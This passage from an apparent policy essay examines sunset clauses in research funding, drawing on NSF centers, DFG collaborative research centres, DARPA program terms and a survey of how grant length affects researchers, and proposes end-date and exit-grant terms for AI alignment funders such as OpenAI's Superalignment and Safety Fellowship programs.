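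Most surviving centers shrank. More than 80% had less money than before, and the median budget of those still active was about $2 million, whereas NSF alone had once given some centers over $4 million a year. NSF's money had often paid for basic research, students and equipment upkeep, which other sponsors were reluctant to fund. Most directors reported more short-term, applied projects as their centers came to rely on companies, although only a few said that fundamental research across disciplines had declined. These are the directors' own accounts, and Williams and Lewis had no comparison group of similar centers that kept their NSF money.

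The early centers didn't fully believe the limit. Most of those in the first two intakes spent much of their transition trying to win a second award, and three from the first intake succeeded. Later centers saw that a second award was unlikely and made other plans sooner. All six centers that closed after a full term came from the first four intakes, but centers in those intakes had also had the most time to close, so the hope of renewal may not be the cause. Most centers that tried for a second award and failed felt the rejection had hurt them, for example by weakening companies' support.

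A high survival rate is good for the people in the centers, but less so for a funder that wants researchers to move on. The limit freed NSF's money for new subjects, but most centers found other sponsors for the old ones. Some people did leave, since 62% of responding centers had fewer faculty members than before. One center that closed questioned why survival should be the goal, arguing that the early centers had already changed engineering education and that many of the industries they served had matured.

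### Limits in Germany and at DARPA

DFG, the German funder that staggers its Priority Programmes, also funds large university research groups for up to 12 years, in four-year periods. Each group has to apply for renewal in the last year of a period. According to DFG's *Collaborative Research Centres*, the 257 groups running in April 2026 cost €909 million a year, or about 23% of DFG's budget. If they all ran for the full 12 years and started at an even rate, about 21 would close each year and free roughly €76 million for new ones. Without the 12-year limit, DFG would have to find that money by increasing its budget or choosing groups to cut.

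The limit hasn't kept demand down. Research Professional News reported that the DFG would shorten funding terms because the number of applications was close to unsustainable. The DFG gave the nine groups that began in April 2026 a first funding period of three years and nine months.

In Germany, DFG's *Proposal Submission in the Collaborative Research Centres Programme* (2026) generally bars a group from proposing extra projects in the last two years of a funding period. This prevents the group from recruiting someone for a project with only a few months of money left. It can still propose projects that transfer its knowledge to outside users until the group itself ends. There seems to be no published study of what German groups keep after their 12 years.

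The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, limits the terms of the program managers who choose its topics. They typically serve less than five years, which gives them a sense of urgency, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. A new manager also has little reason to protect a predecessor's favorite topic. Programs last three to five years on average, after which DARPA moves the money to other priorities. One drawback is lost knowledge. DARPA's *Our Research* warns that former managers may not be available to answer questions.

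DARPA can still pursue a technology for longer than five years by following a promising program with another. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* calls these "multigenerational programs". Each new stage needs a fresh decision, so this resembles a sunset clause with renewal. The claim that short terms produce faster results comes from DARPA itself, and faster results may not be better.

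### Quick results and hard problems

A deadline favors work that can be finished in time. Suppose a researcher with two years of money can choose between a project that should produce a paper in one year and a more important one that needs four. If she has to find a job when the money ends, the longer project will leave her with little to show employers. Announcing the end date early helps her plan, but it may also lead her to choose the shorter project or not to apply at all.

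Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested how much the length of a grant matters to researchers. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities and offered each a hypothetical grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and random length (two to ten years). Each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five, which included taking more risk and working faster.

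Doubling a grant's length reduced the share of professors who chose to work faster by about four percentage points. Overall, 36% chose to do so. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effect of doubling the length was about seven points larger for them than for the others. Professors without tenure may have to prove themselves on a schedule that a longer grant doesn't change.

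In a second experiment, Myers and Tham asked how much money professors would give up for more time. The answer was about $50,000 for an extra year, when the average grant on offer was about $780,000. In their model, the value of a grant is proportional to

amount^0.8 × years^0.2

so a professor would be equally happy with $200,000 over two years or about $152,000 over six. That is a cut from $100,000 a year to about $25,000. It may suit a professor whose university pays her salary, but an independent researcher couldn't live on it.

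The grants in Myers and Tham's experiment were hypothetical, and only about 3% of the people they emailed completed the survey, though those who did had similar funding and publication records to those who didn't. The experiment also varied the length of a grant, not how long a program stays open. A program could close to new applicants after two years and still give each grantee five years of funding.

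Even so, the results suggest that longer grants won't by themselves persuade newcomers to alignment to take on hard problems, because few of them have anything like tenure. A five-year salary might, if five years is long enough that a failed project wouldn't end someone's career. Myers and Tham also conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do. Their model predicts that people who can easily get other money, or who mind risk less, will care less about a grant's length. Short programs may therefore attract people who can afford to lose the money, who are also the people least likely to be stranded when a program ends.

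### Short grants in alignment

OpenAI's Superalignment program offered some short-term funding but had no sunset clause. OpenAI offered its student fellowship for one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue the program if it went well. Students therefore had a reason to expect renewal, but no decision date or criteria. Applicants for the larger grants proposed how many years they needed. A copy of OpenAI's call on a grant directory gives the term as one to two years. Under OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, some grants might be paid annually after a light review of progress. The policy included no notice period and no help for grantees when funding ended.

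The OpenAI Safety Fellowship for outside researchers is shorter still. OpenAI (2026) described it as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows have less than five months to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI promised successful applicants an answer by 25 July, about seven weeks before the start. A fellow who needs three months to find her next position would have to start looking about seven weeks after she arrives.

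Fellows can use these dates to plan for when their funding ends, but can't tell from them whether there will be another fellowship, who will decide, or what would count as success. Five months of funding may be enough to try out alignment research or finish a well-defined experiment, but it would be a poor basis for moving into a research direction that takes years to learn.

The Alignment Project's grants are longer, with a recommended length of 6 to 24 months. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the money can support a PhD student working on a project but isn't meant to cover a full four-year PhD. Further funding is possible but not guaranteed. The agreement ends if the researcher moves to another university, so taking a secure job elsewhere may mean giving up the grant.

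The 15 April deadline in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call applied only to applications and did not cover what would happen to grantees after their grants. No alignment funder seems to have published both an end date for a program and its exit terms before people applied.

### Terms a funder could adopt

A funder that wanted five years of new work on a neglected direction could publish terms like these with its call.

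| Term | Possible rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End date | No new grants after year five and no payments after year seven | NSF and DFG show that such limits are workable, but not that they prevent crowding |
| Last entry | No new recruit starts without enough money to finish the project | DFG has a similar rule, without a published evaluation |
| Renewal test | Outsiders decide by the end of year four whether the direction still needs more people | No direct test |
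| Notice | A year between that decision and the last new grants, and six months' pay if the program closes early | No direct test, though NSF's centers planned sooner once they stopped expecting renewal |
| Final years, for organizations | Smaller payments in the last two years, with a plan for other funding by the midpoint | Reports from NSF center directors, with no comparison group |
| Final months, for individuals | An exit grant worth six months' living costs for anyone without a new job or grant | No direct test |

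The renewal test is the hardest part to write. A test that rewards visible progress will favor the easy problems that Wentworth worries about, and a test based only on the quality of the work will let a crowded direction pass. Reviewers whose salaries don't depend on the outcome should compare the next grant in this direction with the best grant the funder could make elsewhere.

Organizations and individuals need different kinds of support as their funding ends. A center can replace part of its budget with company fees while NSF's payments shrink, but a researcher whose salary is halved still owes the same rent. She would be better off keeping her full salary until the funding ends, then receiving an exit grant if she needs one.

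Exit grants needn't cost much. Giving all 50 winners of the Superalignment grants six months of the program's student stipend would cost about $1.9 million. If only 17 needed it, the cost would be about $640,000, or about 6% of the program's budget.

NSF's ten years would be too long for many alignment topics. Research on sparse autoencoders barely existed in 2023, and a leading group had given it lower priority by March 2025. Even a five-year program could run past a change like that, so a funder might review the topic every year and, if necessary, stop recruiting early while honoring the grants it had already made.

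The promise should also bind the whole organization, since the people who make it may leave. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within months of choosing the winners, so if renewal had been the team's decision, no team would have been left to make it. When each grant begins, a funder could also give the exit money to a university or another nonprofit to hold, so that grantees depend less on the funder's future budget.
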